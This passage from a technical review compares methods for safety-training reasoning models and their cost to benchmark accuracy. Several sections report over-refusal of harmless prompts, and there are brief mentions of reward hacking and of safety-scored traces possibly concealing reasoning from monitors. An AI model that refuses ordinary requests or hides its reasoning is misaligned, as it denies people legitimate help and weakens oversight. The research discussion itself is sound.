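Wang and colleagues trained R1-7B at the lower learning rate on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, including harmless ones. Its average score on five benchmarks went from 60.4% to 60.6%. When trained on all 40,000 examples instead, it scored 59.7%. A smaller model, R1-1.5B, lost 4.2 points with the full dataset, mostly because it solved five fewer AIME problems. Training on long safety traces can therefore reduce benchmark scores very little, at least for models in the DeepSeek family.

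Another retest seems to show the opposite. When R1-7B was fine-tuned on the full dataset, In and colleagues measured a fall from 72.6% to 62.0%. AIME accounts for 6.7 of the 10.6 points, because the number of solved problems dropped from thirteen to five. When they added an instruction to check whether the request was harmful, the same SafeChain model solved fourteen. An instruction unrelated to mathematics can't have restored that much mathematical ability, so the AIME part of the loss is probably noise.

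Testing conditions alone can change scores by more than the losses in dispute. For the untrained R1-8B, the three teams report MATH-500 accuracies of 86.6%, 81.0% and 72.4%. The lowest figure comes from In and colleagues, who cut off answers at 6,000 tokens.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that the reasoning model that lost only 1 GPQA point may have done so because SafeChain's traces resembled what it already wrote, since they come from a model in the same DeepSeek family. R1-7B and R1-8B are DeepSeek models too, which is consistent with this explanation. But the GPQA evidence is weak. After fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model answered two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, and s1.1-32B answered fourteen fewer. If the runs are independent, this gap of twelve questions has a standard error of about fourteen. The DeepSeek model also improved less on safety, with harmful answers falling by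 8.6 points compared with 29.6 for s1.1-32B. Familiar training text may change a model less, which would limit both the capability loss and the safety gain.

### STAR-1 and R1-ACT

Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy only slightly but left the models fairly unsafe. Wang and colleagues tried to do better with a smaller and more selective dataset. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace and answer for each, guided by a written policy for the relevant type of harm. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Of these, 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of them that covered the sources and types of harm evenly.

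They trained five DeepSeek models on this dataset, STAR-1, at the lower learning rate:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 44.2 | 43.0 | 35.8 | 90.3 |
| R1-7B | 60.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 93.3 |
| R1-8B | 56.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 94.6 |
| R1-14B | 70.2 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 95.6 |
| R1-32B | 74.8 | 76.1 | 68.4 | 96.1 |

The average loss is 1.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, the most precise of the five benchmarks, with 12,102 questions from many subjects, only the smallest model lost accuracy (1.3 points). The traces also improved safety. When Wang and colleagues deleted them from the examples and trained R1-7B on the refusals alone, 79.2% of its responses were safe, compared with 93.3% when the traces were included.

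In and colleagues got a similar result with much shorter traces. They observed that reasoning models can usually tell a harmful request from a harmless one when asked, but often comply with it anyway. Each trace in their dataset, R1-ACT, therefore restates the request and judges in one sentence whether it is harmful. If it is, the trace ends with a stock sentence; otherwise, it moves on to a solution. The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain.

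In and colleagues also trained on stripped-down versions of R1-ACT. This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the trace. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage for R1-7B, then for R1-8B. The last column is a test of over-refusal.

| Training data | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 / 58.1 | 79.1 / 79.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 |
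| Refusals without the structured trace | 55.8 / 54.1 | 3.3 / 2.1 | 54.8 / 65.2 |
| Refusals with the structured trace | 69.8 / 58.7 | 4.1 / 7.8 | 22.4 / 25.2 |
| The same, plus 100 harmless requests | 69.5 / 59.8 | 17.1 / 9.8 | 69.6 / 88.0 |

Adding the trace recovered 14 of the 17 points that R1-7B lost with bare refusals. It also made over-refusal much worse, which can't be seen from accuracy on mathematics and code. The 100 harmless requests fixed most of the over-refusal and hardly changed accuracy, but they also made R1-7B comply with more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off. When they added up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to STAR-1, two models refused fewer harmless requests and reasoned slightly better, but their average share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

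### The distribution-gap hypothesis

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops Huang and colleagues' guess about related models into a hypothesis. It proposes that safety training damages reasoning because the training text differs too much from what the target model would write.

The way fine-tuning works makes this plausible. Training raises the log-probability of every token in the examples. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.05 when $p = 0.95$ and 0.95 when $p = 0.05$. Text in an unfamiliar style has more low-probability tokens, so it changes the model's parameters more, and the model uses the same parameters for mathematics.

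Xie and colleagues remedy this with distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), in which the target model rewrites the safety data before training on it. They ask the model to put each trace and each answer, separately, in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases about the rewriting task, they use the original. They then train the model as usual. *ThinkSafe* goes further by having models write their own safety traces from scratch.

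Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal lowered its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on the rewritten version lowered it only to 48.7%. Rewriting recovered 77% of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. The studies in the table below average accuracy over different benchmarks and measure unsafe responses differently, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

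| Study | Model | Training data | Parameters trained, learning rate | Accuracy, before → after | Unsafe responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain, 1,000 harmful requests | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| | | DirectRefusal | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-7B | SafeChain, all 40,000 | All, $10^{-5}$ | 60.4 → 59.7 | 54.6 → 29.4 |
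| | | STAR-1 | All, $10^{-5}$ | 60.4 → 57.4 | 54.6 → 6.7 |
| In and colleagues | R1-7B | R1-ACT | Small add-on, $10^{-5}$ | 72.6 → 69.5 | 79.1 → 17.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 18.5 | 61.7 → 0.5 |
| | | DirectRefusal, rewritten | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 48.7 | 61.7 → 3.7 |
| | | STAR-1 | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 40.7 | 61.7 → 1.6 |
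| | | STAR-1, rewritten | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 44.1 | 61.7 → 1.9 |
| | | R1-ACT | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 21.1 | 61.7 → 1.6 |
| | | R1-ACT, rewritten | All, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 57.8 → 42.3 | 61.7 → 1.6 |

Rewriting clearly helped, but it isn't clear that it did so by closing a distribution gap. In the one rewritten DirectRefusal example that Xie and colleagues print, the trace is "For safety, I must not answer this question." This is neither longer nor more thoughtful than the original, so the recovery doesn't come from teaching the model to think more. It may come from variety, since the original dataset repeats one sentence 1,000 times and the rewrites probably differ from each other. Training on paraphrases by an unrelated model would separate the effects of familiar and varied wording, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

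Their other evidence is a correlation. They compared s1.1-7B's responses on MATH-500 before and after training. Increasing the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 made the responses less similar, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600, replacing all the original examples with rewritten ones made the responses more similar, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But a model that can no longer solve problems will write different responses, so this correlation would appear whatever caused the damage. A better test would measure how improbable each dataset is for the model before training, and check whether that predicts the loss of accuracy. Both experiments also seem to include training on 600 original examples, which gave 16.4% accuracy in the first and 29.0% in the second. If so, repeating the same training can change accuracy by more than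 12 points.

Another problem with the evaluation is that Xie and colleagues allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, which is short for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% scored by an ordinary chat model of the same size. After training on R1-ACT, it scored 4.3%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among MMLU-Pro's usual ten options. Many responses must have contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens or refused. The pattern for DirectRefusal is the same without MMLU-Pro, as the average of the other three benchmarks falls from 67.4% to 20.9%, or to 58.2% with rewriting. The token limit may distort these scores too, especially for models that write long traces.

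The losses in the table vary widely for the same dataset. Training on STAR-1 lowered R1-7B's score by 3.0 points and s1.1-7B's by 17.1, while R1-ACT lowered them by 3.1 and 36.7. The learning rate could explain the difference, since every loss above 5 points in the table occurred at the higher rate. But the studies at that rate also used models from outside the DeepSeek family, so the distribution gap could produce the same pattern. R1-7B also lost 17 points at a low rate when trained on bare refusals, so a low rate doesn't always prevent large losses.

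### Stopping thinking and thinking safely

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal causes the largest capability losses, but these are weak evidence of how much safe reasoning reduces capability, because the dataset contains almost no reasoning. It trains a model to write a one-sentence trace and then refuse. Jiang and colleagues found that even without such fine-tuning, DeepSeek models become much safer when forced to skip the trace, so part of DirectRefusal's effect on safety may also come from the lack of reasoning.

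The model may then refuse harmless requests too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman observed that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refuse to write code. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap on MATH-500 to models repeating safety sentences from the training data, which suggests that some of the "wrong" answers are refusals. A model that refuses a problem may still be able to solve it. The result is the same for the user, but a few harmless examples might be enough to correct the refusals, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The studies would be more useful if they reported refusals and wrong answers separately.

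Such traces are also a poor basis for monitoring. If a model writes the same sentence for every request it rejects, a monitor can learn nothing from the trace except that the model refused.

Training only on harmful requests makes this kind of overgeneralisation more likely. Some reinforcement learning methods mix ordinary mathematics and code problems into the safety data, but none of these teams did. SafeChain and R1-ACT do include harmless requests, and training on either reduced accuracy only slightly in their creators' own tests. STAR-1 includes none and also reduced accuracy only slightly, so harmless requests can't be essential when the traces are good and the updates are small.

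Most experiments also seem to have trained for much longer than safety required. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each dataset, and the share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. This supports In and colleagues' view that the models already recognise harm and only need a prompt to act on it. With DirectRefusal, most of the safety gain therefore comes from the first few examples, while accuracy keeps falling between 100 and 600 examples. Xie and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the ten-example models, which would show whether that gain is possible with almost no loss of accuracy. The ten-example models did over-refuse, answering only 30% to 52% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whereas the model answered all of them before fine-tuning.

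### Training only some of the parameters

If large changes to the parameters cause the damage, restricting the changes should reduce it. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With rank $r = 1$, LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers for it, and can change the matrix in only one direction.

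Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected this to work because earlier research had found that one or a few directions in a model's activations largely control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, however, changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in roughly 40 to 100 directions, as measured by the stable rank. Most of these changes would be unnecessary for refusing, and some might interfere with reasoning.

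Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal made three DeepSeek models, R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B, safe but reduced their accuracy on AIME, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP. LoRA with rank 1, at the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, made them about as safe and kept accuracy close to that of the original models. R1-14B still lost a little on the coding tests and R1-8B on AIME, while R1-7B improved slightly. Higher ranks gave no better trade-off between safety and accuracy, and training only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as training all of them.

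These are among the more reliable measurements in this area, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers per question and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. They are also evidence that the distribution gap is not a complete explanation, because the models lost very little capability even though they were trained on the original one-sentence traces, without rewriting and at the higher learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test whether the models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and they left out jailbreak prompts.

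They offer a theory of when LoRA should work, based on linear regression with two unrelated tasks. In this model, full training on the new task erases the old one. With LoRA, the error on the old task is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}},$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero, $\Delta$ is the number of ranks beyond those the new task needs, and intdim is the number of directions over which the old task is spread. With one spare rank, the bound is 83% of $C$ for an old task with an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, but only 0.8% for one with 118.5. LoRA should therefore protect complex abilities better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that reasoning is complex in this sense and refusal is simple. As a check, they trained a small chat model to refuse, and there LoRA no longer preserved its ability to follow instructions. One small model isn't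 much of a test, but the failure is at least the one they predicted.

LoRA doesn't protect reasoning in every case. When In and colleagues fine-tuned R1-7B on refusals without a structured trace, the model lost 17 points. They used rank-16 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision. The cause may be the higher rank, the 15 epochs of training, or the lack of any trace.

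In 2026, Xie and colleagues combined QLoRA with rewriting and saw no loss of accuracy. On s1.1-7B, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and the share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. It's hard to say how much each method contributed, because the comparison run went wrong. QLoRA on the original DirectRefusal preserved accuracy but left all three safety scores unchanged, as if the training had had no effect.

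Another recent approach is to train all the weights and pull them back towards their starting values. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, do this with the update

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\big[\,g - \lambda\,(\theta - \theta_0)\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the direction that improves safety, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a pull that grows as the weights $\theta$ drift from their original values $\theta_0$. Their method finds $g$ by scoring the outputs of 30 randomly altered copies of the model, so it isn't imitation of example traces, but it addresses the same problem. With only 30 training prompts, it reduced unsafe output from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, and largely preserved its accuracy on a mathematics test. Latif and colleagues tried it on this one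 model, and leave open how well it generalises.

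## Reinforcement learning experiments that score the reasoning for safety

If unfamiliar training text is one cause of the safety tax, reinforcement learning should reduce accuracy less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the model learns from traces it generates itself. But scoring those traces for safety may lead the model to conceal its reasoning.

Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this approach. They applied their method, SAVeR², to three distilled DeepSeek models (R1-1.5B, R1-7B and R1-14B) and to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

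### How SAVeR² trains a model

Training begins with a short warm-up, in which the target model learns to imitate a stronger reasoning model's traces and answers for 100 harmful prompts from the STAR-1 dataset. In each trace, the stronger model assesses the request, identifies the malicious intent and justifies a refusal. In the answer, it refuses and suggests something safe instead. At the 20th step of reinforcement learning, R1-1.5B's average reward was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it.

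Next, Sun and colleagues choose prompts of moderate difficulty. The warmed-up model tries each candidate several times, and its difficulty is one minus the average reward. They drop the easiest tenth and favour prompts near the average difficulty of the rest. This matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns only from differences within a group of responses. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

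$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out. With eight responses, this is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only 8% at $p = 0.01$. A simple safe-or-unsafe reward therefore teaches the model almost nothing on the prompts where it is least safe. When Sun and colleagues picked prompts at random, training did not converge.

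During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful prompt. It gives four scores between 0 and 1, which count equally:

1. Safety assessment. The trace earns half a point for identifying all the main risks in the request, and half for containing nothing harmful itself.
2. Harmlessness. Sun and colleagues describe this score as covering the trace and the answer, but the grading instructions they print cover only the answer.
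3. Consistency. The answer should follow from the trace (0.4 points), add no important new information (0.3) and take the same position on safety (0.3).
4. Usefulness. The answer should offer safe, constructive advice in addition to refusing.

Another model writes guidance for each prompt in advance, such as a list of the risks a good trace should mention. With this guidance, GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.16 without it.

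Each training step also includes mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. Programs check the answers to the mathematics and programming questions, and a model judges the others. The aim is to keep rewarding correct reasoning while the safety scores change how the model responds to harmful requests.

### Gradient projection

Mixing the data doesn't prevent the two goals from conflicting. Let $g_s$ be the change in the model's parameters that most increases the safety reward, and $g_r$ the one that most increases the reasoning reward. If the inner product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, a small step along $g_s$ lowers the reasoning reward. SAVeR² therefore replaces $g_s$ with the closest vector that doesn't conflict with $g_r$:

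$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

Take a model with only two parameters, a reasoning gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a safety gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is $-0.6$, so the formula gives

$$\tilde{g}_s = (-0.6,\, 0.8) + 0.6\,(1,\, 0) = (0,\, 0.8).$$

The corrected gradient no longer works against reasoning. Its squared length is 0.64, down from 1, so 64% of the safety signal remains by this measure. If the original inner product had been positive, the formula would have left the safety gradient unchanged. SAVeR² then adds a multiple of $g_r$ to the corrected gradient and updates the model.

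Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining safety tax after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t^2\, \lVert \tilde{g}_s^t + \beta_1 g_r^t \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ is the weight on the reasoning gradient, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. The learning rate is squared, so small steps keep the bound small. But they give no value for $L$, so the bound doesn't translate into benchmark points. The proof also assumes the exact gradient of the average reasoning reward, whereas in practice the gradient is an estimate from a small batch.

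SAVeR² also weakens the protection by discarding the reasoning examples that conflict most with the safety gradient, which it does to preserve more of that gradient. The guarantee then covers only the remaining examples, which need it least. Suppose one mathematics problem has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$. The safety gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$ conflicts only with the first. If SAVeR² discards that problem, no conflict remains among the examples it kept, so the projection changes nothing and the update makes the model worse at the discarded problem.

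### Accuracy before and after SAVeR²

Sun and colleagues conclude that SAVeR² improves safety "without compromising general reasoning capabilities". The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 → 33.33 | 56.67 → 56.67 | 66.67 → 70.00 |
| MATH-500 | 79.80 → 77.80 | 92.80 → 93.06 | 94.00 → 93.20 |
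| LiveCodeBench | 13.25 → 13.86 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 50.00 → 51.20 |
| HumanEval | 65.24 → 71.95 | 89.63 → 90.24 | 88.41 → 90.24 |
| MMLU | 41.41 → 40.02 | 48.62 → 50.41 | 67.65 → 64.55 |
| Average | 45.94 → 47.39 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 73.35 → 73.84 |

Other methods did worse on average. In the next table, GRPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) use a single score for whether the response is safe. TARS and Alpha-align are other reinforcement learning methods for safety. The last column, Think@1, is the percentage of traces that correctly identify all the risks in a prompt.

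| Training | R1-1.5B, average accuracy | R1-7B, average accuracy | R1-14B, average accuracy | R1-7B, Think@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 | 24.62 |
| STAR-1 (supervised) | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 | 45.38 |
| GRPO | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 | 27.25 |
| PPO | 44.09 | 62.10 | 72.21 | 46.00 |
| TARS | 46.04 | 63.49 | 72.58 | 29.38 |
| Alpha-align | 43.98 | 59.95 | 64.36 | 13.00 |
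| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 | 77.92 |

SAVeR² has the highest average of any trained model at each size, and by far the highest Think@1 at 7B. At 1.5B, its Think@1 is only 30.63, barely above STAR-1's 29.25. The Think@1 comparison somewhat favors SAVeR², because SAVeR² trains the model to do almost exactly what that metric measures.

The averages are too noisy to show that reasoning was unharmed. If each model answered each question once, the difference between two averages has a standard error of almost 3 points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the 30 AIME problems. The observed changes of +1.45, −0.68 and +0.49 points are all smaller than that. These results rule out a collapse like the one after DirectRefusal, but a real loss of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

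The largest fall is on LiveCodeBench, where R1-7B solved 56 of 166 problems after training, down from 66. This fall of 6.0 percentage points could be chance, since its standard error is about 5.3 points. Every other trained version of R1-7B also scored below the original, by between 6 and 17 problems. These results are not independent evidence that training reduces coding ability, because they are all compared with the same baseline score. If that score was high by chance, every method would appear harmful.

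One result suggests that the original R1-7B's baseline score was high by chance. After the warm-up alone, the model solved eight fewer problems, even though its average safety score barely changed (44.03 to 49.72). The warm-up was a single small update, with one pass through 100 examples at a batch size of 128. However, SafeChain reports 39.3% for the original R1-7B, very close to Sun and colleagues' baseline, though perhaps on different problems. Running the original model several more times would largely settle the question.

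MMLU may be better evidence of a loss. If Sun and colleagues used the full standard test of about 14,000 questions, the 3.10-point fall at 14B is more than five times its standard error. But the 1.79-point rise at 7B would then be real too, so the effect of the training isn't consistent across sizes. MMLU also depends more on knowledge than the other benchmarks do, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons less well.

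MMLU is the only capability score for the 671-billion-parameter model. Safety training lowered it from 86.63% to 85.29%, while raising Think@1 from 37.98 to 72.99 and the share of safe answers from 94.63% to 98.80%. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives 90.8% on MMLU for the original model, so testing conditions changed the score by more than the safety training did. Without results on mathematics or code, the experiment can't show whether a model this large keeps its reasoning ability after the training.

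Sun and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models. The probabilities diverged strongly on safety prompts and very little on general ones, as one would expect if the training had left other abilities intact. R1-7B's score fell from 49.79 to 49.64 on GDPval, a test of professional work, and from 16.03 to 15.65 on ProfBench, a test of professional knowledge. These results are compatible with a small loss, so the claim that the projection is "effectively eliminating the safety tax" goes further than the data. By their own formula, R1-7B has a safety tax of 0.68 points.

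### Which parts of SAVeR² matter

Sun and colleagues removed the components one at a time and retrained R1-7B to see what each contributes. The StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak scores are percentages of safe responses, and the trace score combines the safety of traces and answers on the *Beyond Safe Answers* benchmark.

| Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Trace score | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
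|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.57 | 98.40 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |
| No safety-assessment reward | 93.72 | 89.60 | 52.13 | 92.20 | 34.94 |
| No harmlessness reward | 78.17 | 66.40 | 46.07 | 90.60 | 34.34 |
| No consistency reward | 92.76 | 93.20 | 47.85 | 91.80 | 30.13 |
| No reasoning data | 98.29 | 99.20 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| No gradient projection | 98.93 | 97.20 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |

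The projection is the part meant to protect reasoning, but there is little evidence that it does. Without it, the model solved about twelve fewer MATH-500 problems than the complete version and two fewer LiveCodeBench problems. The MATH-500 difference is about 1.4 times its standard error. Without the reasoning data, the model also solved about twelve fewer problems on MATH-500, and six fewer on LiveCodeBench. Both removals lowered scores, as expected, but it would take repeated training runs to show that either component works.

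The safety effects are much larger. Removing the harmlessness reward lowered the StrongREJECT score by 21 points and the WildJailbreak score by 32. If the grader was given only the answer when assigning that reward, as the printed instructions indicate, most of the improvement in answers came from scoring answers. The trace score fell by at least 25 points whenever Sun and colleagues removed any one of the three rewards.

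### Over-refusal

SAVeR² training also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts, which the accuracy figures do not show. On three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original R1-7B refused 4.67% on average, while the SAVeR² version refused 47.67%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for recognising them as safe and answering. This reduced the refusal rate to 22.33%, but also reduced the average share of safe responses from 98.99% to 96.05%. STAR-1 refused 35.00% of the harmless prompts. SafeChain refused 2.00%, but only 59.32% of its responses to harmful requests were safe.

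The results in the earlier tables seem to come from the version that refuses almost half of the harmless prompts. Its scores of 99.57% on StrongREJECT and 98.40% on WildJailbreak match those of the complete model in the ablation table, whereas the version with less over-refusal scored 96.49% and 95.60%. Sun and colleagues don't give separate mathematics and coding scores for the version with less over-refusal, which would be more useful because a developer would probably prefer that version.

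After the extra training, the model still refused 39% of test prompts from FalseReject, the dataset that supplied its harmless training prompts. The grading instructions may contribute to this, because a response earns one of five marks for separating the safe parts of a request from the risky ones, and another for explaining why the model can't address the risky parts. The model can therefore earn marks for caution on a request that Sun and colleagues chose because it was harmless.

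### When a simple safety reward lowers accuracy

Chen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reduced accuracy in some models but not others. They compared it with their own method, Beacon, on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA and GSM8K, but didn't test coding. They sampled eight answers to each question, which makes their figures more precise than Sun and colleagues'. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy before training, after plain GRPO and after Beacon.

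| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 / 75.70 / 78.02 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 / 78.07 / 80.64 | 0.40 / 2.00 / 1.20 |
| R1-7B | 69.18 / 67.53 / 70.50 | 1.20 / 6.40 / 0.40 |
| R1-8B | 67.68 / 63.33 / 67.94 | 0.40 / 25.60 / 0.40 |

With plain GRPO, R1-8B lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, with drops ranging from about 2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 to nearly 10 on AIME. It also began to refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. So training a model on its own text doesn't guarantee a small safety tax, although the distribution-gap hypothesis might suggest that it does.

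Beacon scores the reasoning trace and the answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts, only the safety score counts. On harmless ones, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. A needless refusal with scores of 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty would therefore earn 0.6, instead of the 0.9 it would earn if only safety counted. Beacon also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, it trains the model to imitate a safe reference trace and answer, so the model has something to learn from even when all its own responses are unsafe.

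On Qwen3-8B, adding the separate reward for harmless prompts and the drift penalty reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 14.40% to 1.20% and raised average accuracy from 78.89% to 80.64%. These results suggest that a safety reward does less damage when training also specifies how the model should behave on ordinary requests.

Qwen3-8B's GPQA score rose from 50.69% to at least 57.83% with every method that Chen and colleagues tested, even DirectRefusal with its one-sentence traces. The gains in the table are more likely to come from testing conditions that put the original model at a disadvantage than from safety training making models reason better. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that, compared with supervised baselines, reinforcement learning improved safety while preserving performance on mathematics and GPQA.

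### DeepSeek-R1's rewards for the trace

DeepSeek had already put direct pressure on traces when it trained DeepSeek-R1. The earlier R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one trace, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a language reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

A trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn a language reward of 0.9 on an English prompt. The reward for a correct answer is typically much larger than differences in the language reward, but GRPO can magnify small differences. Suppose four responses are all correct, have language rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and are equal in their other rewards. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the equal rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. On problems that the model already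 solves reliably, the choice of language can therefore determine the whole update.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on R1-7B. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas it otherwise became less consistent as training went on. Mathematics performance was comparable with the reward, but coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek reported these results only as curves, without a table of final scores or error bars. It accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. The test is fairly direct evidence that constraining a trace can slightly reduce performance, though this constraint was on language, not safety.

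DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness reward scored only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward also scored the reasoning trace. The harmlessness scores came from a model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

Accuracy rose during this stage, from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, from 95.4% to 97.3% on MATH-500 and from 64.6% to 65.9% on LiveCodeBench. But the stage also continued to reward correct mathematics and code, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Accuracy can therefore improve in a stage that includes a harmlessness reward on the trace, but these results don't establish what R1 would have scored without that reward.

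DeepSeek limited training on model-based preference rewards to those 400 steps because longer training could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. That reward never scored the trace, so a loss of reasoning ability after reinforcement learning may not result from constraining the trace.

### The missing comparison

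To isolate the cost of scoring the trace, researchers would need to train the same model twice with the same safety reward, showing the grader the trace in only one run, and then test both versions on difficult mathematics and code. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest is by Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared RECAP, which scores only the final answer for safety, with their own method, SARA, using the same 2,000 training prompts. On harmful prompts, SARA's reward is

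$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}},$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace and $k$ is the number before the first one that recognises the harm and moves towards a refusal or a safer alternative. If that sentence comes after five others in a trace of twenty, the factor in brackets is 0.75. If it never comes, $k = N$ and the trace earns nothing.

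| Model and test | Original | Answer scored (RECAP) | Trace and answer scored (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, GSM8K | 85.44 | 86.13 | 86.28 |
| 8B model, MMLU-Pro | 60.98 | 62.32 | 61.74 |
| 14B model, GSM8K | 81.58 | 81.73 | 81.27 |
| 14B model, MMLU-Pro | 56.21 | 55.73 | 56.58 |

The two methods differ by less than a point on every test, and each scores higher on two. Scoring the trace did change its content, since the 8B model's safety-awareness score was 57.8 with RECAP and 75.1 with SARA in a test where an attacker had written the opening of the trace. These results are some evidence that scoring the trace for safety reduces accuracy only a little. However, GSM8K consists of school mathematics that both models mostly solve, and there were no competition problems or coding tests. SARA also rewards early recognition of harm, so the methods differ in more than whether the grader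 sees the trace.

In an even closer comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained one version of the 8B model with a safety classifier's score for the answer alone, and another with the same classifier's score for the trace alone. In the test with the attacker's opening, 99.4% of both versions' answers were safe, but the safety-awareness score for the traces was 57.8 with answer-only training and 64.2 with trace-only training. Zhou and colleagues report only safety results for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether either version lost capability.

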